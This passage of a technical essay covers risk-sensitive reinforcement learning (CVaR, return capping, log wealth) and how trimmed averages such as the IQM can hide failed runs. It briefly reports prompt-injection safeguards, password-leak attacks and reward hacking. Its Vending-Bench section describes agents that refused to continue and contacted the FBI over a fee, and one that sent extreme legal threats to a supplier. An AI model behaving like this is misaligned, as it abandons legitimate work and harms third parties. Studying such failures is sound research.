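The combination also worked on two other tasks. In one, a car follows an erratic driver for 30 seconds. The driver chooses a manoeuvre every 1.5 seconds, with a 0.2% chance each time of braking hard, so about 4% of runs contain an emergency stop. The combined method reduced the average cost of the worst 1% of runs by 28% compared with the other agents. Its agent kept a longer distance and avoided the rare collisions that the risk-neutral agent had. The standard CVaR agent did worse than the risk-neutral one even on CVaR. In the other task, an agent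 rents servers for a website with rare surges of visitors. The standard CVaR agent always kept eight servers running, while the combined method kept five and added more when a surge came.

The sampler must be able to control the training conditions. For example, a developer can make a simulated guard appear more often, but must already know that guards are a source of risk.

### Capping returns instead of discarding runs

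Mead and colleagues keep every run and cap the good ones. Their algorithm, Return Capping,

1. runs the current agent many times;
2. counts any return above a cap $c$ as $c$;
3. trains on all the runs with PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy;
4. estimates the VaR from the uncapped returns and moves $c$ part of the way towards it, but never below a chosen minimum.

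To see why a cap can stand in for CVaR, let $\pi^*$ be the policy with the highest CVaR, and set $c$ to its VaR. If $Q_\pi(u)$ is the VaR of any policy $\pi$ at level $u$, then its capped mean is

$$E_\pi[\min(R,c)] = \int_0^\alpha \min(Q_\pi(u),c)\,du + \int_\alpha^1 \min(Q_\pi(u),c)\,du .$$

A cap can only lower returns, so the first integral is at most $\alpha\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\pi)$, which is at most $\alpha\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\pi^*)$. The second is at most $(1-\alpha)c$. The policy $\pi^*$ reaches both limits, because the worst fraction $\alpha$ of its runs have returns of at most $c$ and the rest have returns of at least $c$. So $\pi^*$ has the highest capped mean, and any other policy with the same capped mean must have the same CVaR.

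For an agent whose own VaR is $c$, the two scores are linked by

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\,E[\min(R,c)] - \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,c .$$

Agent C, which returned 12 in 97% of runs and −1,000 in the rest, has a 5% VaR of 12. A cap of 12 changes none of its returns, so its capped mean is −18.36. The formula then gives $20\times(-18.36) - 19\times 12 = -595.2$, the same CVaR as before.

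The cap has to be the best policy's VaR. Among the three example agents, A has the highest CVaR, and its VaR is 10. With a cap of 10, A scores 10, B scores 5.15 and C scores −20.3. With a cap of 200, B's lucky wins raise its score to 10.85, and it beats A. With a cap of 5, A and B tie because all their returns count as 5. During training nobody knows the best policy's VaR, so the algorithm uses the current agent's. If that VaR is also the lowest return, all runs get the same score and the agent can't learn, so the cap needs a minimum. Mead and colleagues suggest setting this minimum slightly above the CVaR of an agent that does nothing.

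The table compares Return Capping with CVaR-PPO, which applies PPO to the worst runs only.

| Task and $\alpha$ | Risky option | CVaR-PPO | Return Capping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting game, 20% | Large stakes | Lower CVaR | Highest CVaR |
| Driving through a road network, 5% | Usually fast roads with long delays | 6 of 8 training runs learned to reach the goal | Similar to the 6 successful ones |
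| Guarded Maze, free movement, 5% | Passing the guard | 2 of 6 learned the safe route, 1 the short route, 3 neither | 6 of 6 learned the safe route |
| Guarded Maze on a grid, 20% | Passing the guard | Learned the safe route | Learned it in about half as many steps |
| Lunar Lander, 20% | Landing on the right | Landed on the left, too cautiously | Landed well on the left |

Tamar and colleagues' original method did worse. It never reached the goal in the free-movement maze, found no successful policy in Lunar Lander and bet nothing in the betting game. In this version of Lunar Lander, landing on the right earns a random bonus with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 100. The worst fifth of these bonuses average about −70, so landing there raises the mean but lowers CVaR.

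In the road network experiment, the two failed CVaR-PPO training runs matter more than the rest. Mead and colleagues left them out of the main graph to show a more representative baseline, and put the full results in an appendix. Leaving them out favours CVaR-PPO and makes it look similar to the method it was compared with, because the two methods differed in how often training failed.

The choice of minimum cap also had a large effect. In both mazes, agents settled on the short route when the minimum was set to the best policy's VaR, the value recommended on the basis of the proof. A much lower minimum worked better, because all the routes then counted equally at first and the agents explored more of them. A low minimum didn't work reliably in Lunar Lander, where the best results required first training a risk-neutral agent for 400,000 extra steps. The proof doesn't guarantee that training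 will find the best policy it identifies.

### Six bets with sixteen tokens

The betting game can be solved by hand. A player starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets, each with an 80% chance of winning the stake and a 20% chance of losing it. A player who bets everything each time has a probability of $0.8^6 = 0.262$ of winning all six bets and ending with $16\times 2^6 = 1{,}024$ tokens. This strategy gives the highest possible average, about 268 tokens, but the player ends with nothing in the other 74% of games.

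To find the policy with the highest CVaR, assume that the player can bet any amount. Because the bets pay even money, the player can divide $16\times 64 = 1{,}024$ tokens among the 64 possible sequences of wins and losses, as long as winning a bet never leaves the player with fewer tokens than losing it would. For $\alpha = 20\%$, the best division gives an equal amount to each of the 22 sequences with at most two losses and nothing to the others. The player then ends with $1{,}024/22 = 46.5$ tokens in 90.1% of games and with nothing in 9.9%.

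A third policy maximises the expected logarithm of the player's wealth. If the player stakes a fraction $f$, the expected change per bet is

$$0.8\log(1+f) + 0.2\log(1-f),$$

which is highest at $f = 0.6$. A player who always stakes 60% multiplies their tokens by 1.6 after a win and by 0.4 after a loss.

| Policy | Average tokens | Median | Average in worst 20% of games | Chance of ending with nothing |
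|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet everything | 268.4 | 0 | 0 | 73.8% |
| Maximise log wealth | 101.2 | 67.1 | 10.3 | 0% |
| Maximise CVaR at 20% | 41.9 | 46.5 | 23.5 | 9.9% |
| Bet nothing | 16 | 16 | 16 | 0% |

The CVaR policy loses everything in almost one game in ten, because CVaR counts ruin as an ordinary loss of 16 tokens and higher winnings elsewhere in the worst fifth of games make up for it. At $\alpha = 5\%$, the best policy takes much less risk, ending with 18 tokens in 99.84% of games and with nothing in the other 0.16%.

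The logarithm shrinks large wins, so going from 512 tokens to 1,024 is worth no more than going from 16 to 32. But the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so no win can justify even a tiny chance of losing everything. The log-wealth player can still end with less than a tenth of a token, but only after losing all six bets.

Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, trained agents on a similar game. On each toss of a fair coin, the agent gains 50% of its stake on heads and loses 40% on tails, for an average gain of 5%. But an agent that stakes everything multiplies its wealth by $1.5\times 0.6 = 0.9$ for every head and tail, and almost every long game ends near 0. If it stakes 25% of its wealth each time, which maximises expected log wealth, one head and one tail multiply its wealth by $1.125\times 0.9 = 1.0125$.

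They trained one PPO agent on its gains and another on the change in the logarithm of its wealth. Each agent then played 100 games of 1,000 tosses, starting each with a wealth of 100. The first agent's final wealth had a median of 0.00025 and a mean of 115, while the second's had a median of 5,645 and a mean of 15,883. When the first agent played a million games, its mean rose to about 48,000. It did well at the goal it was trained on, but its average came from wins so rare that 100 games contained hardly any.

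The logarithm suits games in which gains and losses are proportional to what the player already has. When returns add up across runs, the average return over a long series of independent runs approaches the plain mean, so this argument gives no reason to use the logarithm. The logarithm also requires a total that stays above zero. An agent that deletes a customer's records may cause far more harm than its own balance could cover, and the logarithm of that balance leaves out the excess harm.

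### Combining the average with a penalty or limit

CVaR ignores everything outside the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs. Other objectives count ordinary runs as well. One of them is entropic risk,

$$-\frac{1}{\lambda}\log E\left[e^{-\lambda R}\right],$$

which has no cut-off. It is close to the plain mean when $\lambda$ is small and approaches the worst possible return as $\lambda$ grows. Because of the exponential, one loss of 1,000 can count for far more than a hundred losses of 10. If large losses are frequent enough, the score becomes minus infinity. For the short route in the Guarded Maze, this happens when $\lambda$ reaches 1/32.

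In *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs*, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2014) combined the average and CVaR in one objective and proved that their training algorithms converge to locally optimal policies. Tamar and colleagues point out that CVaR can also serve as a constraint, with the agent maximising its average return while keeping its CVaR above a set level. A developer can instead limit the probability of a disaster directly. The table shows how these objectives apply to the three example agents.

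| Objective | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropic risk, $\lambda = 0.001$ | 10 | 14.84 | −39.2 | B |
| Entropic risk, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 10 | 7.99 | −649.5 | A |
| Half mean, half CVaR at 5% | 10 | 10.93 | −306.8 | B |
| Mean, if CVaR at 5% is at least 0 | 10 | 16.85 | Ruled out | B |
| Mean, if at most 1% of runs are disasters | 10 | 16.85 | Ruled out | B |
| Plain mean | 10 | 16.85 | −18.36 | B |

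B ranks first under most of these objectives because its rare wins are real and it has no disasters. A ranks first under CVaR alone, and choosing it gives up an average of 6.85 points per run. The constraints exclude C and leave the value of good runs unchanged, so they suit a developer who wants to keep large genuine gains but avoid disasters.

Like a VaR limit, a limit on the probability of disaster ignores how bad the disasters are and leaves the agent free to risk them up to the limit. In the earlier shortcut example, the safe route scores 1, while the shortcut scores 2 in 97% of runs and loses 1,000 in the rest. Suppose the developer relies on a 1% limit and so leaves this loss out of the reward. The highest-scoring policy within the limit then takes the shortcut in a third of its runs, which raises its recorded average from 1 to 1.31, although its true average is −8.69. The limit works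 better when the reward also includes the loss, which in this example would have made the agent avoid the shortcut altogether.

### Whether correct prices are enough

If the reward subtracts the full harm of every disaster, the plain mean already accounts for disasters and ranks C last without any special aversion to risk. A risk-neutral critic can therefore argue that developers should set the penalties correctly and maximise the average. The same argument applies to the Guarded Maze, where the reward already includes the guard's charges and the short route earns more on average. The experiment shows that an agent can learn to avoid large charges, but not that avoiding them would make its user better off.

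The main reply is that developers often don't know the right penalty or probability for a disaster. A rough penalty is sometimes enough. A has a higher plain mean than C as long as the penalty is more than about 55 points, so a developer could underestimate the true loss of 1,000 by a factor of 18 and still choose correctly. But if the disaster had a probability of one in 10,000, the penalty would have to exceed about 20,000 to outweigh C's better ordinary runs. The rarer the disaster, the more the choice depends on estimating an extreme loss. A fixed penalty per run also fails if the harm grows faster than the number of disasters, for example when one software fault affects thousands of customers on the same day.

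Errors in the probability give another reason to use CVaR, which Greenberg and colleagues describe as equivalent to a form of robust optimisation. CVaR at level $\alpha$ is the lowest average return possible if the true probability of each run may be up to $1/\alpha$ times its estimate. At 5%, the factor is 20, so C's disasters could rise from 3% of runs to 60%:

$$0.6\times(-1{,}000) + 0.4\times 12 = -595.2 .$$

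CVaR thus protects a developer whose tests understate the frequency of disasters by a factor of up to 20. The critic can answer that the developer should raise the estimated probability of disaster directly, which would leave the value of B's wins unchanged. Neither approach helps if the tests contain no disasters and the developer estimates their probability as 0, because multiplying 0 by 20 gives 0.

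### A shared risk budget for language-model agents

Researchers have begun to apply tail measures to agents built on language models. In *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026) present a safeguard called TAS that leaves the model unchanged and checks each step before the agent continues. TAS

1. samples 200 possible outputs for the proposed step;
2. gives each a cost, using fixed rules and the judgement of a second language model;
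3. takes a weighted average of the costs in the worst 5%;
4. compares this with the remainder of a budget of 20 points that covers the whole task.

If the estimate exceeds the remaining budget, TAS rejects the step and the agent tries another. After several rejections, for example three, TAS ends the task with a safe reply. If the step fits, TAS subtracts its estimate from the budget, so a series of moderately risky steps can use up the budget even if each would pass alone. Under the fixed rules, the estimate is 0.4 for a low-risk step that only reads data and at least 26.4 for a critical, irreversible one. The second model then adjusts these estimates. Without that adjustment, one critical, irreversible step would exceed the whole budget, and fifty low-risk reads would use it up.

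Pan and colleagues tested TAS mainly against prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into the text that an agent reads. On Agent Security Bench, direct attacks on four language models succeeded in 76.9% of cases without a safeguard and 45.2% with TAS. When TAS used the average cost of all sampled outputs instead of the average of the worst 5%, attacks succeeded in 78.9% of cases. This comparison may overstate the benefit of using the worst 5%. The average over all outputs is lower, so more steps stay within the same budget, and a smaller budget might have reduced the difference.

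Within the worst 5%, TAS gives higher costs more weight. Pan and colleagues also report that removing these weights raised the success rate of direct attacks on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, from 40.4% to 67.5%. This increase is hard to explain, because the largest weight is only about 5% greater than the smallest, so removing the weights should change little.

They also report false alarms and misses for GPT-4o on a second benchmark, AgentDojo.

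| Safeguard | Reported false alarms | Reported misses | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.26% | 47.51% | 56.74% |
| TAS | 36.68% | 3.93% | 63.32% |
| GuardAgent | 65.07% | 5.04% | 34.93% |
| AgentSentinel | 89.81% | 4.96% | 10.19% |

TAS looks much better than the other safeguards, which miss few attacks but leave most of the work undone. However, the reported false-alarm rate appears to count every unfinished task, including those the agent would have failed anyway, because the rate and the share of completed tasks add up to 100% in every row. Even an agent with no safeguard, which can't raise a false alarm, has a rate of 43.26%. How often TAS wrongly blocks harmless steps therefore remains unknown. TAS also takes 2.34 times as much computation as an agent without a safeguard, mostly because of the sampling.

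TAS uses a tail measure to decide which steps to allow, but the attack tests score it by a success rate. They show that TAS stops many attacks, without showing how bad the remaining ones are.

### Training models to fail predictably

A developer may test a model on a million inputs and then deploy it on billions, so the worst failures may never appear in the tests. CVaR training can improve the worst known runs, but it doesn't make the unseen ones easier to predict. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) therefore fine-tune models to make forecasts from small tests more accurate.

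Schwarzer and Niekum give each input a risk score for how close the model comes to failing, such as the probability that it reveals a secret. An existing forecasting method plots the highest scores from a small test against how rare they are, fits a straight line, and extends it to the size of the deployment. The forecast is too low if the deployment contains a rare, dangerous kind of input that the test lacks. During training, Schwarzer and Niekum repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test and a large simulated deployment, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast's squared error.

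A model could also become more predictable by failing more often. In one experiment, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest probability of a leaked password rose from about 0.11 to more than 0.5. The main version of the method prevents this by using only adjustments that would lower an input's risk score.

In the password experiment, a small language model had instructions to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were strong attacks, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none and a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. On passwords that the model hadn't seen in training, the method reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for training the model simply to lower its risk scores. Both methods lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude, so improving the forecast didn't reduce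 safety.

The advantage was smaller for an agent that had to cross a grid while avoiding traps. About 0.15% of the grids contained many traps. Forecast training reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, and ordinary training on returns reduced it by a factor of 15. After a further correction of the forecasts, the factors were 52 for forecast training and 26 for ordinary training. Forecast training also raised the agent's average return by 27%, compared with 18% for ordinary training.

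Schwarzer and Niekum also used real user prompts marked as toxic, and measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. Before fine-tuning, the forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tested. They then trained one small model with a variant of the method that changes the model as little as possible. This reduced the total squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 held-out sets of prompts.

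A model can also lower its risk score without becoming safer. The password score covers only the first token of a reply, so a model could learn to leak the password later in the reply. To check for this, Schwarzer and Niekum sampled 8,064 longer replies from each version of a larger model. The original leaked the password in 388 of its replies, and the trained versions leaked it in none. But they trained only models of at most 8 billion parameters, and tested them only on the kinds of input included in training. If the training set lacks a dangerous kind of input, the forecast could still be too low.

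## Trimmed averages in reinforcement learning benchmarks

Researchers who compare training algorithms usually have few results, because each one requires training a new agent. Five training runs on each of 50 or more Atari games take over 1,000 days on a graphics processor. The games also differ so much that one high score can outweigh dozens of others. Agarwal and colleagues recommended the interquartile mean (IQM) to address both problems, and many papers now use it. The IQM drops the lowest quarter of results as well as the highest, so whether it is a good measure depends on what those low results are.

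### Medians and lucky draws

Agarwal and colleagues studied Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games in which an agent gets only two to three hours of play to learn each game. Earlier papers had mostly used three or five training runs per game and compared algorithms by the median of their game averages. Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times on every game, then repeatedly drew small sets of runs from the 100 to see how much a published median depended on luck.

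The medians varied a lot. Published scores ranked the algorithm OTR above another, DER, but the larger data set suggests that DER may be better. Medians from few runs are also biased, because noise in the game averages changes which games rank in the middle. For a third algorithm, SPR, the expected median differed by 0.03 between five runs and 100, more than a third of SPR's average lead of 0.08 over a rival. The bias differs between algorithms, so it doesn't cancel out when they are compared.

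Agarwal and colleagues also compared the algorithm SPR with a copy of itself whose scores they had raised by a fixed percentage. Using medians, they needed 25 training runs to detect a 25% improvement and 100 to detect a 10% improvement. Without any increase, two sets of 100 runs could still differ by 20%. The interquartile mean (IQM) detected the same improvements with far fewer runs and had much less bias, mainly because it averages the middle half of all the scores, while the median depends on only one or two games. For SPR, the expected value of the IQM changed by 0.006 between three runs and 100, compared with 0.05 for the median.

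The plain mean has a different weakness, which is that a very high score on one game can raise it a lot. On a larger benchmark of 55 games, two algorithms scored above 50 on James Bond, on a scale where an average human scores 1. A score of 50 on one game adds 0.9 to the mean over 55 games, almost as much as playing every game at human level. Such a score can be legitimate, because the scale divides by the gap between a human's score and a random player's, so a good agent can score very high wherever that gap is small.

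This argument applies only to high scores. On Atari, an agent that learns nothing scores about 0, so a very hard game can't lower the mean as much as James Bond raises it. Capping high scores would solve the problem without dropping the lowest quarter of scores.

### Performance profiles and the optimality gap

Agarwal and colleagues did not want researchers to rely on the IQM alone. They also recommended performance profiles, which are curves showing what share of training runs score above each threshold $\tau$. With $N$ runs on each of $M$ games, the curve is

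$$\hat F(\tau) = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{x_{m,n} > \tau\} .$$

The median score across all runs is the threshold at which the curve crosses one half, and if no score is negative, the area under the curve is the mean. Two algorithms' curves often cross. On the 55 games, a larger share of IQN's runs than Rainbow's scored above thresholds of 2 or more, but Rainbow was ahead at lower thresholds.

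A single training run can move the curve by at most $1/MN$, or one part in 130 for 26 games with five runs each. This keeps one outlier from changing the curve much, but it also limits what the curve shows about disasters. On a plot that starts at 0, a run that scores −100 looks the same as one that scores −1. The curve shows how often runs fail, but it shows how badly they fail only if the plot extends down to the worst score.

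The optimality gap, the average shortfall from a target score, caps scores at the target and leaves lower scores unchanged. Using it changed the ranking of algorithms on the 55 games. Newer algorithms had typically improved on average but seemed to do worse on the games where they were still below human level. In an appendix, Agarwal and colleagues also suggest reporting the mean of the lowest 25% of runs, the same quarter that the IQM drops from the bottom. This is CVaR at 25% applied to the pooled scores.

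### The worst games of strong agents

A year earlier, Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, had used capped scores to show where strong agents failed. Their agent was the first to beat the average human on all 57 games of the standard Atari benchmark. They limited each normalized score $s$ to the range from random play to human level:

$$\max\{\min\{s, 1\}, 0\} .$$

The table gives results in percent, so 100 is human level. MuZero plans ahead with a learned model of the game, and R2D2 (bandit) is an older agent with one of Agent57's components added.

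| Score over the 57 games | Agent57 | R2D2 (bandit) | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4,766 | 5,462 | 5,662 |
| Median | 1,933 | 2,358 | 2,382 |
| 40th percentile | 1,091 | 1,299 | 1,173 |
| 20th percentile | 325 | 304 | 171 |
| 5th percentile | 117 | 93 | 0.03 |
| Capped mean | 100 | 96.9 | 89.9 |
| Games above human level | 57 | 54 | 51 |

MuZero had the highest mean and median of the six agents in the full comparison but the lowest capped mean. It scored 27,469 on Beam Rider, which alone adds 482 points to its mean, but it did no better than random play on Venture.

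An IQM of these game averages would have hidden the failures, because it drops the 14 lowest of the 57 games, including all six where MuZero didn't beat the human score. MuZero was ahead of Agent57 at both the 40th percentile and the median, so MuZero would probably have had the higher IQM.

The capped mean has a floor at 0, so an agent far worse than random counts the same as a random one, whereas the optimality gap would count the difference. It also can't rise above 100, so no later agent could improve on Agent57 by this measure. Badia and colleagues point out that MuZero's scores show how much higher the uncapped average could go.

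Their percentiles are also taken across games rather than training runs. They averaged each game's scores over three training runs (six for Agent57) and reported the highest average reached at any point in training, except for MuZero, whose scores came from its own paper. This method averages any failed run with successful ones, and it lets an agent that collapses late in training keep its earlier peak score. Taking a maximum can also reverse a comparison between algorithms. The published result for CURL, another algorithm in the Atari 100k study, was the best of ten evaluations during training. DER had seemed worse, but when Agarwal and colleagues applied the same rule to it, it scored far above CURL's published result.

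### Failed runs on a single task

Patterson and colleagues agree that the IQM makes sense across a collection of games. Pong is nearly trivial and Montezuma's Revenge is nearly impossible without prior knowledge, and either can skew a comparison. They say Agarwal and colleagues told them this was the IQM's original purpose. They object to using it on a single task, where every score comes from the same algorithm under the same conditions, so a very low score means that the algorithm sometimes produces a bad agent, as DQN did in Lunar Lander and Cliff World.

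A small set of training runs can miss rare failures. When DQN is trained on PuddleWorld, a small navigation task, about 5% of runs end very badly, so the chance that ten runs include no failure is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. In one example, all ten runs went well, so the average was too high and the variation between runs was too low. Four of the confidence intervals calculated in that example missed the true mean, as estimated from 250 runs.

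For this example, they found that about 20 runs were enough to show the variation and 30 to estimate the average. These numbers are not a safe general rule, because that many runs can miss rare failures. If each run has an independent 5% chance of failure, there is a 36% chance of seeing no failures in 20 runs and a 21% chance in 30. Comparing two algorithms' failure rates takes even more runs. On a different set of tasks, *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) reports that 93 training runs are needed to detect a difference of ten percentage points in how often training succeeds.

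More runs would eventually correct the mean, but not the interquartile mean (IQM). With ten runs, the IQM drops the two lowest, so a failure counts only if at least three runs fail, which happens in about 1% of experiments. With 1,000 runs, it drops the lowest 250, which include all of the roughly 50 failures. It therefore gives a precise estimate of how DQN performs when it doesn't fail. Patterson and colleagues ask researchers to consider whether they want to know the IQM or chose it because it lets them do fewer runs.

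Trimming can also hide rare successes. Patterson and colleagues trained 1,000 DQN agents in Mountain Car with the same settings. Most ended with a return near −450 and some near −250, and the mean was about −425. If every agent was close to one of those two values, about one in eight did better, and an IQM would drop all of them.

### Time limits that act before the average

A time limit changes the results before anyone aggregates them. In Mountain Car, as described earlier, it sets a minimum return, so neither a plain mean nor CVaR can show the larger losses that would have occurred without it.

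The step limit also affects learning. When an episode reaches it, the environment moves the agent back to the start, which Patterson and colleagues compare to picking up a robot stuck in a corner. An agent that would have wandered for thousands of steps gets many fresh attempts. The 200-step limit therefore makes the task easier, as well as making the measurement more lenient. Patterson and colleagues recommend either setting a very high limit or fixing the total number of steps in an experiment instead of the number of episodes.

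In many Atari games, by contrast, a time limit caps the best agents' scores, because a good player keeps collecting points. The usual evaluation lasts 30 minutes, while human record-holders played for hours.

### When runs and games share one ranking

The usual IQM pools scores from all games and training runs, so the lowest quarter can contain both ordinary results on hard games and failed runs on easy ones.

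Suppose an algorithm has five training runs on each of four games. Every run scores 0.1 on the first game, 0.9 on the second, 1.1 on the third and 8 on the fourth. The table shows what happens if one run fails and scores −100 instead. The optimality gap uses a target of 1, and a lower gap is better. The capped mean averages each game's runs first and then caps the result.

| Failed run | Mean | IQM of all 20 runs | IQM within each game, then mean | Optimality gap | Capped mean, as in *Agent57* |
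|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.53 | 1.00 | 2.53 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| On the first game | −2.48 | 1.00 | 2.53 | 5.26 | 0.725 |
| On the second game | −2.52 | 0.92 | 2.53 | 5.30 | 0.525 |
| On the fourth game | −2.88 | 0.90 | 2.53 | 5.30 | 0.50 |

A failure on the hardest game doesn't change the pooled IQM, which already excluded that run. A failure on another game pushes one of the 0.1 scores into the middle half and lowers the IQM slightly. The drop would be the same if the failed run had scored 0 instead of −100. Trimming within each game hides the failure wherever it occurs. The capped mean falls, but by no more than the failed game had contributed. Only the plain mean and the optimality gap reflect the failure's full size.

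Yang, Mustafin and colleagues (2026), in *SUN*, compared methods that teach agents to explore, scoring how much of each environment the agents covered during training. One variant of their method collapsed in some training runs on the two hardest mazes. On one of these mazes, it averaged 0.091 with a standard deviation of 0.249, compared with 0.323 and 0.055 for the main version. The variant still ranked second by the pooled interquartile mean (IQM). It ranks third by the mean of the environment averages in their table and fifth by the median.

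The median reflected the variant's collapses partly by luck. In one maze, the collapses pulled its average from the upper half of its 13 environment scores into the lower half, which changed the median. In the other maze, where it did worst, its score would have been in the lower half even without the collapses. If it had collapsed only in that maze, it would have ranked second by the median too.

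Researchers disagree about whether dropping such runs is an advantage. Yang and colleagues use the IQM because, they say, it "reports typical performance without being driven by either tail". *R2R2* (2026), which proposes a way to stabilise agents that learn many times from the same experience, argues that the IQM "masks" the collapsed runs of competing methods. R2R2's lead is wider by the mean than by the IQM, which the paper attributes to preventing collapses. This argument favours the paper's own method, whereas the main version of SUN came first by every aggregate that Yang and colleagues tried. Still, a developer who can train only one agent needs to know how often training collapses, which the IQM doesn't show.

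### Reporting in 2025 and 2026

The IQM with a 95% confidence interval is now common in Atari research. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it best practice, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) teaches it together with performance profiles. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) reports both for 26 games, with five training runs each. It justifies the IQM by the very high scores agents get on easy games such as Breakout, Boxing and Krull, a reason that again concerns only the upper tail.

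Papers that report the IQM can differ in which scores they trim. *VITA* (2025) pools the scores from every combination of task and training run on a set of simulated robot tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) tests agents on altered versions of Atari games and averages the scores across each game's versions before trimming. This stops games with many versions from dominating the result, but good scores on some versions of a game can offset a failure on another.

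Some papers use the IQM in the way Patterson and colleagues warn against. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) drops the top and bottom quarter of runs separately at each point in training, so it can drop different runs at different points. With eight runs, every agent could collapse and recover at some point, and the curve would barely show it if no more than two had collapsed at once.

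*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tests ways to stop agents from exploiting flaws in their reward functions. For each of four environments, it reports the interquartile mean (IQM), which drops the two best and two worst of nine training runs. If an agent still exploited the flaw in one or two runs, the IQM could leave out exactly those runs. The paper also plots the plain mean of all nine runs, so readers can check for this.

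In the largest of these studies, *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) used the IQM and the optimality gap to compare ten algorithms that learn from recorded data, across 114 data sets. They warn that "aggregates can hide more than they show", and the two measures sometimes put different algorithms first, as they do on a group of simulated movement tasks. The choice of tasks also affects which algorithm comes first. When they picked ten of their 57 robotics and movement data sets at random, an algorithm other than the overall winner came first by both measures about a quarter of the time.

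Their main scores leave out some poor results before either measure applies. For each algorithm and data set, they tried up to about 200 settings and averaged only the best quarter. This is reasonable for a developer who will tune the algorithm equally well, but readers learn little about how the algorithm performs with a bad setting.

Other papers report the lower tail directly. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) gives the worst result, the average of the worst 20% of runs and the share of runs above a threshold, alongside the mean. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) plots the final return of all 50 training runs for each method. In a simulated gene-therapy task, the agents trained with a standard algorithm fall into two groups. In 16 of the 50 runs, the agent completed a necessary sequence of steps at most 15% of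 the time. An IQM would drop the 12 lowest runs, so the score would leave out most of those failures.

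## Repeated tests of language-model agents: profits, discarded runs and rare harm

In the Atari studies, each score came from a newly trained agent, so the interquartile mean (IQM) dropped whole agents. Tests of language-model agents usually repeat the task with the same trained model, and each run is one attempt. Evaluators mostly average the results or count successes, and sometimes leave out runs they consider invalid. These methods aren't called trimming, but they can also hide disasters.

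### A simulated vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested whether language models can run a small business over months of simulated time. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a vending machine. It has to find suppliers, order goods by email, stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash. Another language model writes the suppliers' replies, and a formula calculates sales from the prices, the choice of products, the day of the week and the weather. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages, but ends early if the agent can't pay the daily fee for ten days in a row.

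The score is the agent's net worth at the end: its cash plus its unsold stock at wholesale prices. Each model ran five times, and one person did the task once for comparison. The models are long outdated, but the paper reports enough about individual runs to show what different ways of averaging would hide.

| Agent | Mean net worth | Worst run | Runs that ended with a gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,217.93 | $476.00 | 3 of 5 |
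| o3-mini | $906.86 | $369.05 | 4 of 5 |
| Human | $844.05 | $844.05 | 1 of 1 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582.33 | $420.50 | 2 of 5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $571.85 | $476.00 | 1 of 5 |

Most failures began with a small misunderstanding. An agent would try to stock the machine on the morning of the delivery date given in a supplier's email, before the goods arrived later that day. The agents often concluded that something had gone badly wrong, and they rarely recovered. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed, reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime and refused to go on. In its worst run, o3-mini typed its commands as ordinary text for about 1,300 messages, so none of them took effect. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly believed that a supplier had kept its money without delivering, and sent the supplier increasingly extreme legal threats.

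These breakdowns lower the score only a little. Sonnet's lowest net worth, $476, is the starting balance minus twelve days of fees. No agent can lose much more than its $500, while a good run can earn thousands, so the long tail of scores in this benchmark is at the top. The score also leaves out harm to other people. A real supplier might have sued over Haiku's threats, but the simulation had no penalty for them.

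### What a median of five runs would show

Sonnet's mean doesn't describe a typical run. The figures in the table imply that its three successful runs averaged about $3,375, while the other two ended at or just below $500. The median of five runs is the third-best, which for Sonnet is the weakest success, so it would not show the two failures or how much the best run earned.

For Gemini 1.5 Flash, the median has the opposite effect. Four of its five runs failed within days without a sale, and the other must have ended with between $883 and $955. The median is therefore below $500 and does not reflect the only success. The median still gives a better idea of what to expect from a single run than the mean of $572, which suggests a modest profit.

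The interquartile mean (IQM) of five runs leaves out the best and worst runs and averages the other three, if the number dropped from each end is rounded down. If each run has an independent 20% chance of derailing, 67% of five-run tests contain at least one derailed run. A derailed run stays in the IQM only if two or more derail, which happens in 26% of tests. The median run is derailed in only 6% of tests.

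The loss would matter more if the score included outside harm. If one of Sonnet's two failed runs had also led to a $10,000 legal bill, the mean would fall by $2,000 to about $218. The median wouldn't change, and the IQM would fall by at most $8.

Reporting the worst run, as Backlund and Petersson do, avoids this problem but can favor agents that give up early. Such an agent pays few fees and never risks its money on stock, so it loses little even in its worst run. By this measure, Gemini 1.5 Flash ties with Sonnet for first place among the models, even though it failed in four runs out of five.

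Vending-Bench 2, the current version, lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the benchmark's headline score is the money the agent holds at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs, the company behind both versions, estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000.

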